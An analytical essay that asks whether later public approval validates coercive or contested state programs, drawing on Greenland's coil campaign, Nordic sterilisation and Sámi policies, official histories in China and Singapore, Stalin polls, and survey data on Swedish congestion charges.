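Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953, and Denmark ran Greenland's health service until the end of 1991. In the 1960s Danish officials came to see the island's high birth rate as an obstacle to better housing and health. After a trial of intrauterine devices, or coils, in 1966 and 1967, doctors fitted them across the country. Jacobsen and Barsoe (2026) report for Reuters that the authorities believed smaller families would raise living standards. Other accounts give less flattering motives. Deutschlandfunk's *Opfer von Zwangsverhütung in Grönland bekommen 40.000 Euro Schmerzensgeld* (2026) mentions the fear of rising costs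 to the state, and McGwin's *Denmark had an involuntary IUD programme in Greenland* (2022) mentions the wish to have fewer children born to unmarried young women.

BBC News' *Greenland contraception scandal victims hear Danish PM's emotional apology* (2025) reports that at least 4,000 women and girls had a coil by the end of 1970, about half of all Greenlandic women of childbearing age. Some were only 12. The known consequences include heavy bleeding, serious infections and infertility. Yet the official inquiry, *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991* (Jensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), uses the heading "Success story and cracks of criticism" for one passage on how the coil was received between 1968 and 1971.

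In April 2019 two women told the Greenlandic newspaper Sermitsiaq that doctors had fitted them with coils without their consent. The story became a political issue only in May 2022, when the Danish broadcaster DR released a podcast with more women and some former doctors. Denmark and Greenland agreed on an inquiry that year. The researchers collected accounts from 354 women about 488 events, and reported in September 2025. Two weeks later the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in Nuuk, the capital of Greenland. Jens-Frederik Nielsen, who leads Greenland's government, apologised for the cases from 1992 onwards, when the island was running its own health service.

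Women have been able to apply for compensation since 1 July 2026 (B.T., *Knap 100 har på to uger søgt om erstatning i grønlandsk spiralsag*, 2026). The Danish parliament passed the compensation law in late August by 100 votes to 10 (El Español, *Dinamarca indemnizará a miles de mujeres de Groenlandia*, 2026). By 4 September, 353 women had applied (B.T., *De første kvinder har fået godtgørelse i spiralsag*, 2026), and the first four had received awards (Veirum, *De første fire kvinder er blevet tildelt godtgørelse i spiralsagen*, 2026). A separate lawsuit by 143 women should reach court in 2027. The Greenlandic authorities are also investigating what happened after 1991.

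Greenland's government had asked four experts whether the campaign violated human rights and whether it was genocide. They split into two pairs, which published separate reports on 28 August 2026. According to Jacobsen and Barsoe, both pairs concluded that doctors had violated women's rights by giving them contraception without valid consent, and neither concluded that there had been a genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group at least in part. Jonas Christoffersen and Jensine Nedergaard found no evidence that any official or doctor ever had this intent. Dalee Sambo Dorough and Miriam Cullen thought that contraception alone could not prove intent, but that a court with all the evidence might still infer it. They also saw reason to believe that Denmark had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, because it learned of a serious risk as early as 1969 and did too little.

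The experts also disagreed about numbers. Christoffersen and Nedergaard accepted that women had suffered wrongs but held that nobody could establish the extent. Greenland's justice minister complained that their report did not fulfil the task her government had set, but the way the evidence was gathered gives some support to their claim about the extent.

### Who comes forward

Commissions hear from people who are alive, reachable and willing to talk. Jensen and colleagues are unusually open about how this shaped their evidence. Their witnesses were between 48 and 89 years old. The oldest would have been about 32 at most when the coil trial began in 1966, so the inquiry has no testimony from women who were older than that at the time. Many of those women would have had several children and perhaps different reasons for wanting or refusing a coil.

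Danish archive law also forbids researchers to contact people they have identified from restricted records, and the team followed the same rule in Greenland. They also chose not to approach women who had already spoken to the media, so every woman had to contact the researchers first. The researchers set aside accounts of events after 1991 because these fell outside their mandate, which excluded other women.

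The staff are even harder to hear from. The team interviewed only 11 people who had worked in or around the program, aged 65 to 94. But officials of the time wrote most of the surviving documents, and patients wrote almost none. Jensen and colleagues say that without the women's accounts, the patients' view might have stayed invisible.

Testimony cannot show how many women were fitted with coils without their consent, because the researchers do not know what share of those women came forward. Suppose 4,000 women had coils and 300 reported that they never consented. (The BBC puts the real number of such cases in the inquiry at over 300, though some date from after 1970.) The researchers would receive 300 accounts if 1,000 women had not consented and 30 per cent of them came forward, but also if 3,000 had not consented and 10 per cent came forward. Wald dealt with the same problem by using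 outside knowledge of how hits on aircraft were spread. The equivalent here would be a random sample of women from the old patient files, but the archive rules did not allow the researchers to contact them.

Christoffersen and Nedergaard are therefore right that the total is uncertain, but it may well be large. The women described between 65 and 98 events in each of Greenland's five present-day municipalities, so a single reckless doctor or badly run clinic could not have produced that pattern.

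Calls for testimony are probably biased in the opposite direction from household surveys. A woman who asked for a coil and was happy with it has little reason to contact an inquiry, so the 354 accounts shouldn't be treated as a poll. But some women with the most to say also stay silent, out of shame or habit. Inger Platou, who woke from what she had been told was a minor operation to find that she had a coil, told Jacobsen and Barsoe, "We are very deferential to authority because we are colonial children." People who have learned to defer to the state through such a program may also be less likely to complain about it.

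The gaps in the evidence differ from case to case. The Swedish sterilisation archives record almost everyone who had the operation, but often not whether they wanted it. The Vipeholm files record what the residents ate and what happened to their teeth, but not their views. The Sámi commissions have hundreds of detailed personal accounts but no list of the people the policy applied to. More interviews would do little to improve the sterilisation figures, and we could not learn what a Vipeholm resident would have said through better archive work.

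### Were the harms incidental?

A defender can accept all these findings and reply that the harms were incidental, meaning that they were regrettable excesses and the programs could have done the same good without them. If that is true, the benefits don't excuse the harms, because the people in charge could have avoided them and still achieved what they wanted. If the benefits did depend on the harms, anyone who calls the programs a success has to explain why it was right to make these particular people suffer them.

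The defence is weakest for Swedish sterilisation. The program's aim was to prevent certain people from having children, so no gentler version would have produced the same result. The law presumably benefited women who wanted the operation, but helping them didn't require coercing others. A more promising defence is that sterilisation was incidental to the welfare state as a whole. This is plausible for pensions or schools, since other European countries had them and sterilised far fewer people. But the welfare state also made sterilisations easier to carry out, because officials could threaten to take away benefits the state was paying a mother.

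At Vipeholm the benefit came out of the harm, because the researchers learned what sugar does by watching teeth decay. Ross's point that other subjects were available suggests that they could have learned it another way. Two Finnish trials from the 1970s show what an alternative might have looked like. *Turku sugar studies. V* (1976) reports on 125 people in three groups, two of which had almost all the ordinary sugar in their diet replaced with fructose or the sweetener xylitol. *Turku sugar studies XVIII* (1975) reports on a chewing gum trial in which most of the 102 subjects were dental and medical students. The researchers kept one person out of the sugared-gum group because that person already had too much decay.

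The comparison is imperfect because the Turku trials came more than twenty years later and compared kinds of sweetener, whereas the dentists at Vipeholm also wanted to know how much it matters when people eat sugar and in what form. The students who chewed sugared gum also ran a risk, but as dental students they understood it, and nobody had to let their teeth rot to get an answer. The Swedish dentists could probably have given much the same advice without ruining anyone's mouth, though perhaps some years later.

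For Norway, the answer depends on what we count as the benefit. If the benefit is that Sámi children learned Norwegian and could get jobs, bilingual schools might have achieved most of it, as they did across the border from the invented hill country. I know of no comparison that measures this for the real schools. If the benefit is a country with one language and one culture, losing the others was the policy's intended result. The Storting's decision to pay for language courses suggests that most of its members no longer see such uniformity as a benefit.

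Land is a harder case than language, because a child can speak two languages but a mine and a reindeer pasture often cannot share the same ground. Sweden gained timber, ore and power from land that the Sámi had used, and at least part of that gain depended on their loss. The conflict continues. Glans writes in *Sanningskommissionen kräver ursäkt från staten* that the state mining company LKAB wants to open a new mine in Kiruna, and that the chairman of Gabna, a Sámi reindeer-herding community, says it would be the end of Gabna. A defender of the mine can argue that Sweden's gain is worth this harm, but would have to accept that both come from the same use of the land.

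We can't tell how much of the fall in births in Greenland depended on coercion, because nobody knows how many of the women had not consented. Suppose again that 1,000 of the 4,000 had not, and that none of them would have agreed if asked. Then 3,000 would have had a coil anyway, and the program would have kept three quarters of its effect without coercion. If 3,000 had not consented, it would have kept only a quarter. Either way, we don't know how much the fall in births raised living standards, because Denmark was spending heavily on modernising Greenland in the same years.

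The weaker defense that nobody foresaw the harm may hold when a doctor gives a willing patient a new device and it causes an infection. It is less convincing when the patient is a 12-year-old who has not agreed to anything, because the lack of consent is much harder to overlook than the risk of infection.

### What happened to the good reputation

None of these four programs could easily be called a success today. The wider welfare states seem to have kept their good reputation, although I have found no survey that measured opinion before and after the revelations. Swedes argued furiously for a few weeks in 1997 but did not turn against public health care or pensions. Persson described the compensation as "a symbolic gesture to make up for past wrongs", treating the problem as one that belonged to the past. The Nordic ideal evidently still existed in 2026, almost thirty years after Zaremba's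 articles, when ArcticToday published *Truth and reconciliation commissions test the Nordic ideal*.

One can consistently admire the pensions and condemn the sterilisations, but some of what people admire about these states also made the harm possible. Officials were in touch with nearly every family, and most people trusted them. A state with few doctors in remote towns could not have fitted half the women of Greenland with coils in a few years. Praise for the reach of the Nordic welfare state should take this harm into account, whatever the overall verdict.

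Sámi critics still doubt that the favourable picture can include them. In a Dagens Nyheter interview quoted by Glans, the reindeer herder Jörgen Stenberg says he expects little to change because Sámi rights do not fit Sweden's image of itself. Unlike the commissions in Norway and Finland, Sweden's has "truth" but not "reconciliation" in its name. ArcticToday's *What comes after truth* attributes the omission to the Sámi Parliament, which had pushed for the process since 2014.

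These states deserve credit for holding the inquiries. Sametinget notes that most truth commissions follow violent conflicts, while the Nordic and Canadian ones examine the policies of democracies in peacetime. But the inquiries took a long time to come, and the push for them usually came from outside the government: from a journalist in Sweden, the Sámi parliaments, and two women in Greenland who told their story to a newspaper. The inquiries also depended on archives. Ratzka noted that Sweden is famous for its comprehensive statistics, and without them Zaremba could not have written that the state had sterilised 63,000 people. A government that kept poor records, or burned them, might have done the same and kept its good reputation.

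## How do official histories and schoolbooks shape the verdict?

Even good records lead to a critical verdict only if someone turns them into a story and persuades other people that it matters, as the delay before Sweden's sterilisation scandal showed. A government that runs the schools has a large advantage in doing this.

### How a caning disappears from history

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot studied how power affects which parts of the past people hear about. One of his cases is the Haitian Revolution, a successful slave revolt that the West long failed to acknowledge. Overland's *Silencing the past* (2020) quotes his list of four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, assemble archives, write narratives, and decide what was significant.

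Suppose a teacher in the invented hill country canes a girl for speaking her own language. If he does not record it in the school's punishment book, there is no source. If he does, a clerk may throw the book away when the school closes, while the ministry keeps the examination results. If the book reaches an archive, the historian the ministry hires for the program's fiftieth anniversary may never ask for it. Even if she reads it and describes the canings, a textbook author can give them half a sentence in a chapter about rising incomes.

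Whether a gap in the historical record can be filled later depends on how it arose. Nobody recorded the residents' opinions at Vipeholm, so historians can't recover them. Sweden's sterilisation figures were recorded, but people left them out when they wrote the country's history, so a journalist could still publicise them. Such gaps can arise without anyone planning them, as when a clerk discards records to free shelf space.

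Checking facts won't catch the last kind of silence. Trouillot discusses a history park that Disney planned, with historians hired as consultants. He thought such a park could be as accurate as the average history book, so accuracy was not the main issue. Similarly, every sentence in a hill schoolbook could be true even if the book had twelve pages on incomes and one line on the canings.

### Two official verdicts

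In June 1981, nearly five years after Mao Zedong's death, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a written verdict on the Party's own past, the *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of Our Party*. The resolution blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political persecution that began in 1966, and called it the worst setback since the founding of the People's Republic. But it judged his merits primary and his errors secondary. Deng Xiaoping, who supervised the drafting, wanted a summing-up that would help people unite and look ahead.

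The party's 1981 resolution on its history contains no percentage, although people often say that the party declared Mao "70 per cent right". Mao had used that ratio in 1956 to grade Stalin, and in 1977 Deng recalled that Mao would have been satisfied with the same grade for himself. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the countryside, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. A percentage would have raised the question of how the party weighed those deaths. The resolution acknowledges "serious losses to our country and people" but gives no death toll. The party's next resolution on its history, in 2021, kept the condemnation of the Cultural Revolution but gave far more space to achievements, especially those since Xi Jinping took power in 2012.

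Since 1997, Singapore's schools have taught the government's story of survival through National Education, a program meant to build loyalty and a shared sense of history. Pupils learn that a small island without natural resources overcame communist subversion and racial riots, separated from Malaysia in 1965 and prospered under capable leaders.

Historians disagree about why the authorities detained more than a hundred people without trial in Operation Coldstore in February 1963. The detainees included leaders of the main opposition party, and the government has always described them as part of a communist conspiracy. Thum Ping Tjin, who worked from declassified British files, argues that evidence of such a conspiracy was lacking and that the motive was political. Kumar Ramakrishna defends the official view and argues that the communist network was real. If he is right, the arrests can be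 defended as protecting public order, whereas on Thum's account the ruling party removed its strongest rivals a few months before an election. A pupil who learns only the government's version will probably judge the founding generation more favourably.

### Can a textbook change what people approve of?

An official story matters little if pupils forget it after the exam. The best evidence that they remember it comes from China, where the government introduced new high-school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied the effects in *Curriculum and Ideology*. The education ministry had said openly that schooling should form "a correct worldview" in pupils. The word "election" appears 120 times in the new books, up from 2, and "market economy" 67 times, down from 208.

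Provinces switched textbooks in different years, and each switch applied only to pupils entering high school that year or later. Two pupils a year apart in the same province could therefore live under the same officials but study different books. In 2013 the researchers surveyed 1,954 Peking University undergraduates online. They compared the difference in attitudes between year groups in provinces that had switched with the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of anything that affected a whole year group across China.

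The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means a change in the direction the government wanted, and p is the probability of a result at least this large if the books had no effect.

| Attitude or behaviour | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | 0.006 |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | 0.004 |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribery is rare | +0.16 | 0.015 |
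| Doubt about ordinary people's political judgment | +0.16 | 0.067 |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 | 0.40 |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Political activity | +0.08 | 0.38 |

The share of students who were sceptical of free markets also rose, by about 9 percentage points. Students' sense of being Chinese rather than citizens of the world hardly changed. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and other bodies outside the government also changed little, so the books had not simply made them more trusting. On a typical question, about 8 in 100 of the students who would otherwise have rejected the government's preferred view came to hold it.

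The students may have learned which answers are acceptable without changing their minds. Cantoni and colleagues reply that the survey was private, that most of the questions did not resemble exam questions, and that the answers varied widely. On trust in local government, the most common answer was 3 out of 5 under both curricula, while the share answering 4 rose by almost 12 percentage points. If students had memorised a correct answer, the most common one would probably have changed. Only 18.6 per cent of undergraduates had responded, so the researchers also took a paper version to students who had ignored the first survey. Eight of the twelve effects, including those on trust in officials, had the same direction in that group as in the first survey.

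The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks in the table. When the researchers allowed for students from the same province resembling each other across year groups, the p-value for trust rose from 0.006 to 0.062, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The p-values for bribery and Chinese democracy stayed below it. When the researchers let each province have its own trend over time, the effect on belief in Chinese democracy fell to 0.12 and was no longer clearly different from zero, but the effect on trust held up well, at 0.22. There is therefore good evidence that the books changed some attitudes, but the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

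It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other pupils. Peking University students had learned their textbooks unusually well, which might make the effects larger than elsewhere, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which might make the effects smaller.

Some of the change may have come from learning facts. Students who had used the new books were more likely to know that China elects village heads, and knowing this may reasonably lead someone to see the country as a little more democratic. But better conduct by officials can hardly explain the rise in trust, since students a year apart had lived under the same officials.

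A quarter of a standard deviation is a modest shift, but it can decide a close vote. In the hill country, 65 per cent of residents approved of the schools. If their attitudes follow a bell curve, and the schoolbooks shifted everyone by as much as the Chinese books shifted trust in officials, approval would have been 55 per cent without the books. The same shift would have turned 45 per cent approval into a majority. Cantoni and colleagues compared two official curricula, so they did not measure the effect of state schooling relative to teaching that the state does not control, which could be much larger. Their textbooks covered politics rather than history, so the study is only indirect evidence about verdicts on the past.

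### Stalin's approval rating

Joseph Stalin's rule over the Soviet Union was partly a violent attempt to make people live by one conception of the good life, and it caused the deaths of millions. The main source on what Russians now think of him is the Levada Center, an independent pollster that Russian law requires to label its publications as the work of a "foreign agent".

Levada Center interviewers visit people at home and ask, "In general, what is your attitude towards Stalin?" (*Dynamic of Stalin's Perception*, 2019). People choose from a card of possible answers. Admiration, respect and sympathy count as positive, dislike, fear and disgust count as negative, and people can also say they are indifferent. The share giving a negative answer fell from 43 per cent in the early 2000s to 12 per cent by 2018 (Levada Center, *The Perception of Stalin*, 2018).

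The latest figures, in Levada Center's *Отношение к фигуре Сталина в июле 2026 года* (2026), show that 59 per cent of Russians viewed Stalin positively in July 2026, down from a peak of 63 per cent in 2023. Respect accounted for 44 per cent, admiration for 8 per cent and sympathy for 7 per cent. A quarter were indifferent and fewer than a tenth negative. Asked whether Stalin was a "great leader", 56 per cent agreed, twice as many as in 2016.

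The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asks Ukrainians the same two questions. The table combines its results, as reported in LB.ua's *7 українців вважають Сталіна "великим вождем"* (2026), with the Russian results, including the 2012 figure from KHPG, a human rights group in Kharkiv.

| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude, 2012 | 28% | 23% |
| Positive attitude, 2023 | 63% | 4% |
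| Positive attitude, 2026 | 59% | 3% |
| "Great leader", 2021 | 56% | 16% |
| "Great leader", 2023 | 54% | 9% |
| "Great leader", 2026 | 56% | 7% |

In 1991 and 1992, Russians and Ukrainians gave almost the same answer when asked whether Stalin was a great leader. Both had lived under his rule and used Soviet schoolbooks. Their answers are now 49 points apart. Nothing Stalin did can explain that gap, so the explanation must lie in what has happened since the early polls. Ukrainians' disapproval is partly a product of politics too. Their parliament recognised the famine of 1932–33 as genocide in 2006 and banned Soviet symbols in 2015, and Russia's invasion gave them a strong reason to reject a hero of the Russian state. The polls also now cover a different population, because interviewers cannot reach occupied areas and millions of Ukrainians have fled abroad.

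It is uncertain how much of Stalin's rise in Russian opinion comes from official history. Carnegie Endowment's *The Stalin Puzzle* (2013) found that his rehabilitation coincided with Vladimir Putin's presidency, but many other things changed in those years. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the false belief, flattering to Stalin, that Germany's attack in 1941 took the Soviet Union by surprise. By then his purges had badly weakened the army's leadership. A sociologist gave The Moscow Times (2019) a rival explanation, that Russians praise Stalin as a symbol of justice to criticise a government they find unfair. The 2026 figures fit this poorly, since respect for Stalin was slightly more common among people who approved of Putin and thought the country was on the right track.

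### What the polls can measure

The wording of a question makes a large difference to poll results. In 2019, 70 per cent of Russians told the Levada Center that Stalin had played a positive role for the country, and 51 per cent had a positive attitude to him. According to DFRLab's *Stalin Revived and Admired in Russia* (2019), 46 per cent thought the human casualties of his era were justified. Only the last of these questions comes close to measuring endorsement, and it is the only one on which he fell short of a majority.

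Alexei Minyailo, a Russian opposition politician, thinks it is useless to ask people about their attitude to Stalin because they can like him for any reason, even his well-cut jacket. In *Три вопроса к россиянам* (2026), he suggests asking whether they would give their flat to the state without compensation, work for collective-farm credits instead of wages, and apply for a permit before visiting the next region. The answers would show whether people want to live under such a system, but not whether they think it was right for the 1930s, though someone who admires the program and would refuse to live under it should have some explanation.

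Fear is another problem. Інше ТВ's *Чверть росіян відчувають гордість від війни* (2026) reports a talk by Alexei Levinson of the Levada Center, who said that Russians answer more freely when asked about the country's direction than when asked about Putin. In September 2026, 80 per cent approved of Putin but only 60 per cent thought the country was on the right path. Part of this gap may reflect the different questions rather than fear, since people can support a president and still dislike the country's direction.

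Fear probably does not explain most of the rise in Stalin's approval. If the true share with a positive view were still 28 per cent, as in 2012, more than half of the people who gave a positive answer in 2026 would have been pretending. They could more easily have chosen "indifferent" from the answer card, as a quarter of respondents did. However, a poll cannot correct for critics who refuse to open the door to interviewers.

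If the 59 per cent is roughly sincere, and later approval is enough to validate a program, that approval counts in favour of Stalin's. Counting only the approval of people who lived through a program would exclude nearly all of these respondents, since a Russian who was 18 when Stalin died in 1953 would have been 91 in 2026. But it would also exclude most living admirers of the early Nordic welfare state. The Nordic states did far more good and far less harm than Stalin's, but defending them on that ground means judging programs by what they did rather than by whether people later approved of them.

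### When official accounts get revised

The obvious reply is that official histories do not last for ever and that, given enough time, the verdict will be corrected. Archives open, independent historians publish, and states hold inquiries, as the Nordic states did.

New rulers sometimes correct the official account. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, three years after Stalin's death, and several of the Chinese leaders behind the 1981 resolution had themselves suffered in the Cultural Revolution. Such leaders can open files closed to everyone else, but they have little reason to go further than suits them. Khrushchev had served Stalin and said little about his own part in the purges. Deng's generation condemned Mao's last decade but did not question the party's right to rule.

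Corrections from outside the government can go further, but they depend on records that the government has not destroyed and cannot keep closed. Sweden had such records, but Singapore has no rule that releases government files after a fixed number of years, and critics of the official account have relied heavily on files in London. Where the records leave out the people affected, as in Greenland, the correction depends on living witnesses. Critics must also be able to publish safely, and a parliament or court must be willing to respond.

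Russia met several of these conditions around 1990 but later stopped meeting them. Researchers gained access to many Soviet files, and the organisation Memorial collected the names of Stalin's victims. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered Memorial to close. Yury Dmitriev, a historian of Stalin's terror, is serving a prison sentence that KHPG calls a reprisal. In a Levada poll published in June 2020, 41 per cent of young Russians knew little or nothing about Stalin's repression. The share of Russians who viewed Stalin negatively fell from 43 per cent to less than a tenth during these decades, although the evidence against him had not weakened.

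The same approval rate is therefore better evidence in some countries than in others. Most Swedes apparently kept supporting their welfare state after hearing the case against it in 1997, whereas a young Russian who respects Stalin may never have heard the case against him.

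## Do people come to approve of a policy because it works or because it is in force?

Approval of a policy often rises after it takes effect, even in countries where critics can publish freely. This rise is evidence that the policy is good only if a worse policy would have received less approval.

### Why a driver might change her mind

Suppose a driver opposes a new bridge toll and approves of it a year later. She may have learned that it works, because the queues have gone. She may have found that it costs her less than she feared. She may have adapted by taking the train and coming to like it. Or she may have rationalized the toll, meaning that she views it more favorably because it is there and she can't avoid it.

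Another possibility is status quo bias, a preference for whatever arrangement is already in place. It can come from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Suppose the toll is €2, the time it saves is worth €1.50 to her, and she counts losses double. Before the toll starts, she compares a gain of €1.50 with a loss that feels like €4, so she opposes it. Once she is used to the toll, abolishing it would gain her €2 but lose her the time, which feels like losing €3, so she opposes abolition, although the toll and the time saved haven't changed. If she weighed gains and losses equally, she would want to abolish the toll, because it leaves her 50 cents worse off.

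A pollster who asks only whether people approve of a policy before and after it takes effect cannot tell whether they came to approve of it because it works or because it is in force. But we should expect other evidence to differ depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | When approval should rise | Who should change most | What else should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that it works | As results appear | People who notice the results | Belief in the benefits |
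| Smaller costs than feared | In the first weeks or months | People who expected to lose most | Estimates of the cost |
| Adaptation | Slowly | People whose habits it disrupted | Habits and tastes |
| Status quo bias | Once the policy feels normal | Everyone, to some extent | Resistance to going back |
| Rationalization | As soon as it is certain or in force | People who cannot avoid it | Perhaps memories of life before it |

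Ideally, researchers would interview the same people several times, starting before the policy takes effect, and ask what they expected, noticed and paid. They would also interview people in a similar place without the policy, since opinion might have shifted anyway.

### The Stockholm congestion charge

The best data come from Stockholm's congestion charge, a fee of €1 to €2 for driving into or out of the inner city on weekdays. Officials introduced it to reduce traffic and pollution, not to promote a way of life, so it is not a perfectionist policy.

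The charge began badly. Before the 2002 election, the Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls. Her party then needed the Greens' support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a trial of the charge. The official who ran the trial later said that local Social Democrats saw it as "the most expensive way ever devised to commit political suicide". Of the newspaper articles on the subject, 39 per cent were negative and 3 per cent positive. Opponents asked for a referendum because they expected to win it.

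Stockholm's congestion charge trial began in January 2006, and traffic to and from the inner city fell by about 22 per cent. By the referendum that September, 42 per cent of newspaper articles were positive, and 53 per cent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. Some surrounding municipalities also held votes, but only ones where polls already showed a majority against. Eliasson's overview, *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014), notes that adding these votes produces a majority against, though the selective voting means the combined total isn't a fair count either. A new centre-right government, whose parties had opposed the charge, brought it back in August 2007.

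*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) analysed six surveys of between 1,600 and 3,040 people each. The table shows the percentage, excluding the undecided, who would vote for the congestion charge, and what people believed about its effect on congestion.

| Survey | Would vote yes | Large benefits | Some benefits | No benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 43 | 25 | 56 | 19 |
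| 2005, before the trial | 34 | 19 | 59 | 22 |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53 | 31 | 53 | 17 |
| December 2007 | 65 | 31 | 55 | 14 |
| 2010 | 67 | 15 | 62 | 24 |
| 2011 | 68 | 22 | 53 | 24 |

*The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that support in the city had passed 70 per cent by 2013. Part of the rise in the table comes from a change in the area surveyed. The surveys up to 2006 covered the whole county, while those of 2007 and 2010 covered only the city, where support was about 3 points higher. Even so, support nearly doubled in two years.

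Support for the charge rose much more than changes in beliefs about its benefits can explain, although most commentators thought that people had changed their minds because they saw it working. At any given time, people who believed in the benefits were much more likely to support the charge. In 2005 support was 63 per cent among people who expected large benefits, about 35 per cent among those who expected some, and about 6 per cent among those who expected none (the last figure is inferred from the overall support of 34 per cent). If each group had kept its level of support, the change in beliefs by 2007 would have raised overall support to 40 per cent, but it rose to 65. By 2011 beliefs had slipped back enough that the same calculation gives 34 per cent, half the actual figure. Eliasson's more detailed version, which also allows for how much people paid, leaves most of the rise unexplained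 too.

Support more than tripled even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion. The 2011 question was worded differently, and people may have come to mean something different by "some benefits", but these problems would have to be very large for the popular explanation to be right.

The popular explanation is right that Stockholm's congestion charge worked, but wrong that people approved of it mainly because they thought it worked. Measurements showed that its effect on traffic stayed roughly constant, so the residents who stopped believing in large benefits were probably mistaken. Public approval of the charge was right, but it is poor evidence that the charge worked, since people might also have approved of one that failed.

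The surveys are also evidence against the idea that support rose mainly because drivers found the charge cheaper than they had feared, since support did not rise most among the people who paid it.

| Would vote yes (%) | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2011 | Rise from 2005 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car | 68 | 62 | 77 | 83 | 21 |
| Car, never pays | 47 | 32 | 53 | 69 | 37 |
| Pays sometimes | 29 | 24 | 44 | 63 | 39 |
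| Pays often | 21 | 15 | 30 | 53 | 38 |

Car owners who never paid changed their views almost exactly as much as those who paid often. Relief probably played a part, because people had also feared crowded trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures, which mostly did not happen.

Support among frequent payers rose from 15 to 53 per cent, but each survey used a new sample, and by 2011 some of the drivers who minded the charge most had presumably stopped crossing the boundary. The 2011 category was also looser and included people who crossed only a few times a week. However, average support among all car owners also rose, from at most 32 per cent in 2005 to at least 53 per cent in 2011, and drivers moving between payment groups cannot change that average.

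Eliasson thinks most people had no settled opinion on road pricing and based one on their views about a more familiar subject, such as taxes or the environment. In the debate before the trial, supporters made the charge sound like an attack on driving, which may explain why support fell even among car owners who would never pay it. After the referendum, politicians promised the revenue to a new motorway bypass, every party accepted the charge, and it became a dull technical matter.

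This account is plausible, but the surveys can't confirm it. Stockholmers got used to the charge in the same years that they voted on it, heard all the parties endorse it and stopped reading about it in the newspapers. A comparison with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, has the same limitation. Attitudes in the three cities had been similar before Stockholm's charge began, but *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) found much higher support in Stockholm afterwards, even after controlling for other influences. Something about Stockholm's experience made the difference, but that experience included the politics around the charge as well as the charge itself.

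The referendum result is a small clue about whether the charge had to be in force to be popular, because officials had switched it off before the vote. Support in the city was 53 per cent in the referendum, compared with about 56 per cent in April, an estimate that assumes the usual 3-point gap between city and county. The difference may mean nothing, since voters are not the same people as survey respondents, but support evidently did not collapse once the charge was gone.

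### Gothenburg, where approval fell again

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013. Börjesson and Kristoffersson report that support fell from just over 30 per cent in 2011 to 27 per cent just before the start, then rose to 51 per cent in a poll in the autumn of 2014. But 55 per cent had voted to abolish the charge in a referendum just before that poll. The poll may have differed from the vote because the 22 per cent of respondents who were undecided leaned against the charge, or because its supporters were more willing to answer a poll.

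Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed Gothenburg residents by post before and after charging began, to separate the possible causes of the rise in support. They concluded that status quo bias was the main cause. Changes in beliefs and in related attitudes, such as views on taxation, contributed a little, and benefits larger than people had expected contributed nothing. This fits the Stockholm results well. However, status quo bias is hard to observe directly, and a cause the survey didn't ask about could easily be mistaken for it.

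Costs and benefits still affect people's opinions. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Congestion Charges on Public Opinion* followed car owners in Gothenburg and found that paying more made them less favourable, though what they paid mattered less than the effects they expected and whether they thought the charge was fair. These factors can explain why some drivers like the charge more than others do, even if they don't explain why drivers in general have come to like it more.

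By March 2016 support in Gothenburg was falling, although the charge was still in force. In 2015 the authorities had raised the peak fee by 22 per cent to bring in money, not because the roads needed it. Public debate had also turned to the West Link, a rail tunnel partly funded by the charge, with expected benefits worth only 45 per cent of its cost. Status quo bias therefore does not guarantee lasting approval. People seem to have responded to a real fault in the policy, or at least in the use of its revenue.

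Comparing the two cities gives a rough test of whether approval depends on how well a policy works. Gothenburg's charge achieved less, cutting traffic by about 12 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in Stockholm, and shortening journeys in a smaller part of the road network. If approval followed results closely, it should have risen much less in Gothenburg. But it rose by 24 points there in a little under two years, and by about 28 points in Stockholm over a similar period, after allowing for the change from county to city. The pollsters asked different questions, so even this small gap is uncertain. Support was always lower in Gothenburg, including before the charge began, when there were no results to judge.

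The later decline is also ambiguous. In 2016 Stockholm raised its peak fee by 75 per cent and put new revenue towards metro lines with an even worse benefit-cost ratio, tentatively estimated at about 0.3. Börjesson and Kristoffersson nevertheless described support there as still growing, while *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports a slight fall in support after officials revised the systems. If bad value for money were enough to turn people against a charge, support should have fallen at least as much in Stockholm as in Gothenburg.

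Researchers have also found that support rose after charges began in London, Milan and Norway. But we can observe this only in places that introduced them. Edinburgh, Manchester and Copenhagen tried and failed to do so, and nobody knows whether their residents would have come to support the charges. Politicians may be more likely to persist where they expect opinion to improve, so the observed cases probably overstate how readily people adapt.

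### Forgetting one's earlier opinion

Researchers can't simply ask people why they changed their minds, because many don't know that they did. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of all Stockholm respondents, including the undecided, who would vote for the charge rose from 30 to 49 per cent, so at least 19 in every 100 people must have moved to "yes". In the 2006 survey, 29 in 100 said that they had become more positive that year. When researchers asked a new sample about the same year in December 2007, only 13 in 100, less than half as many, remembered becoming more positive.

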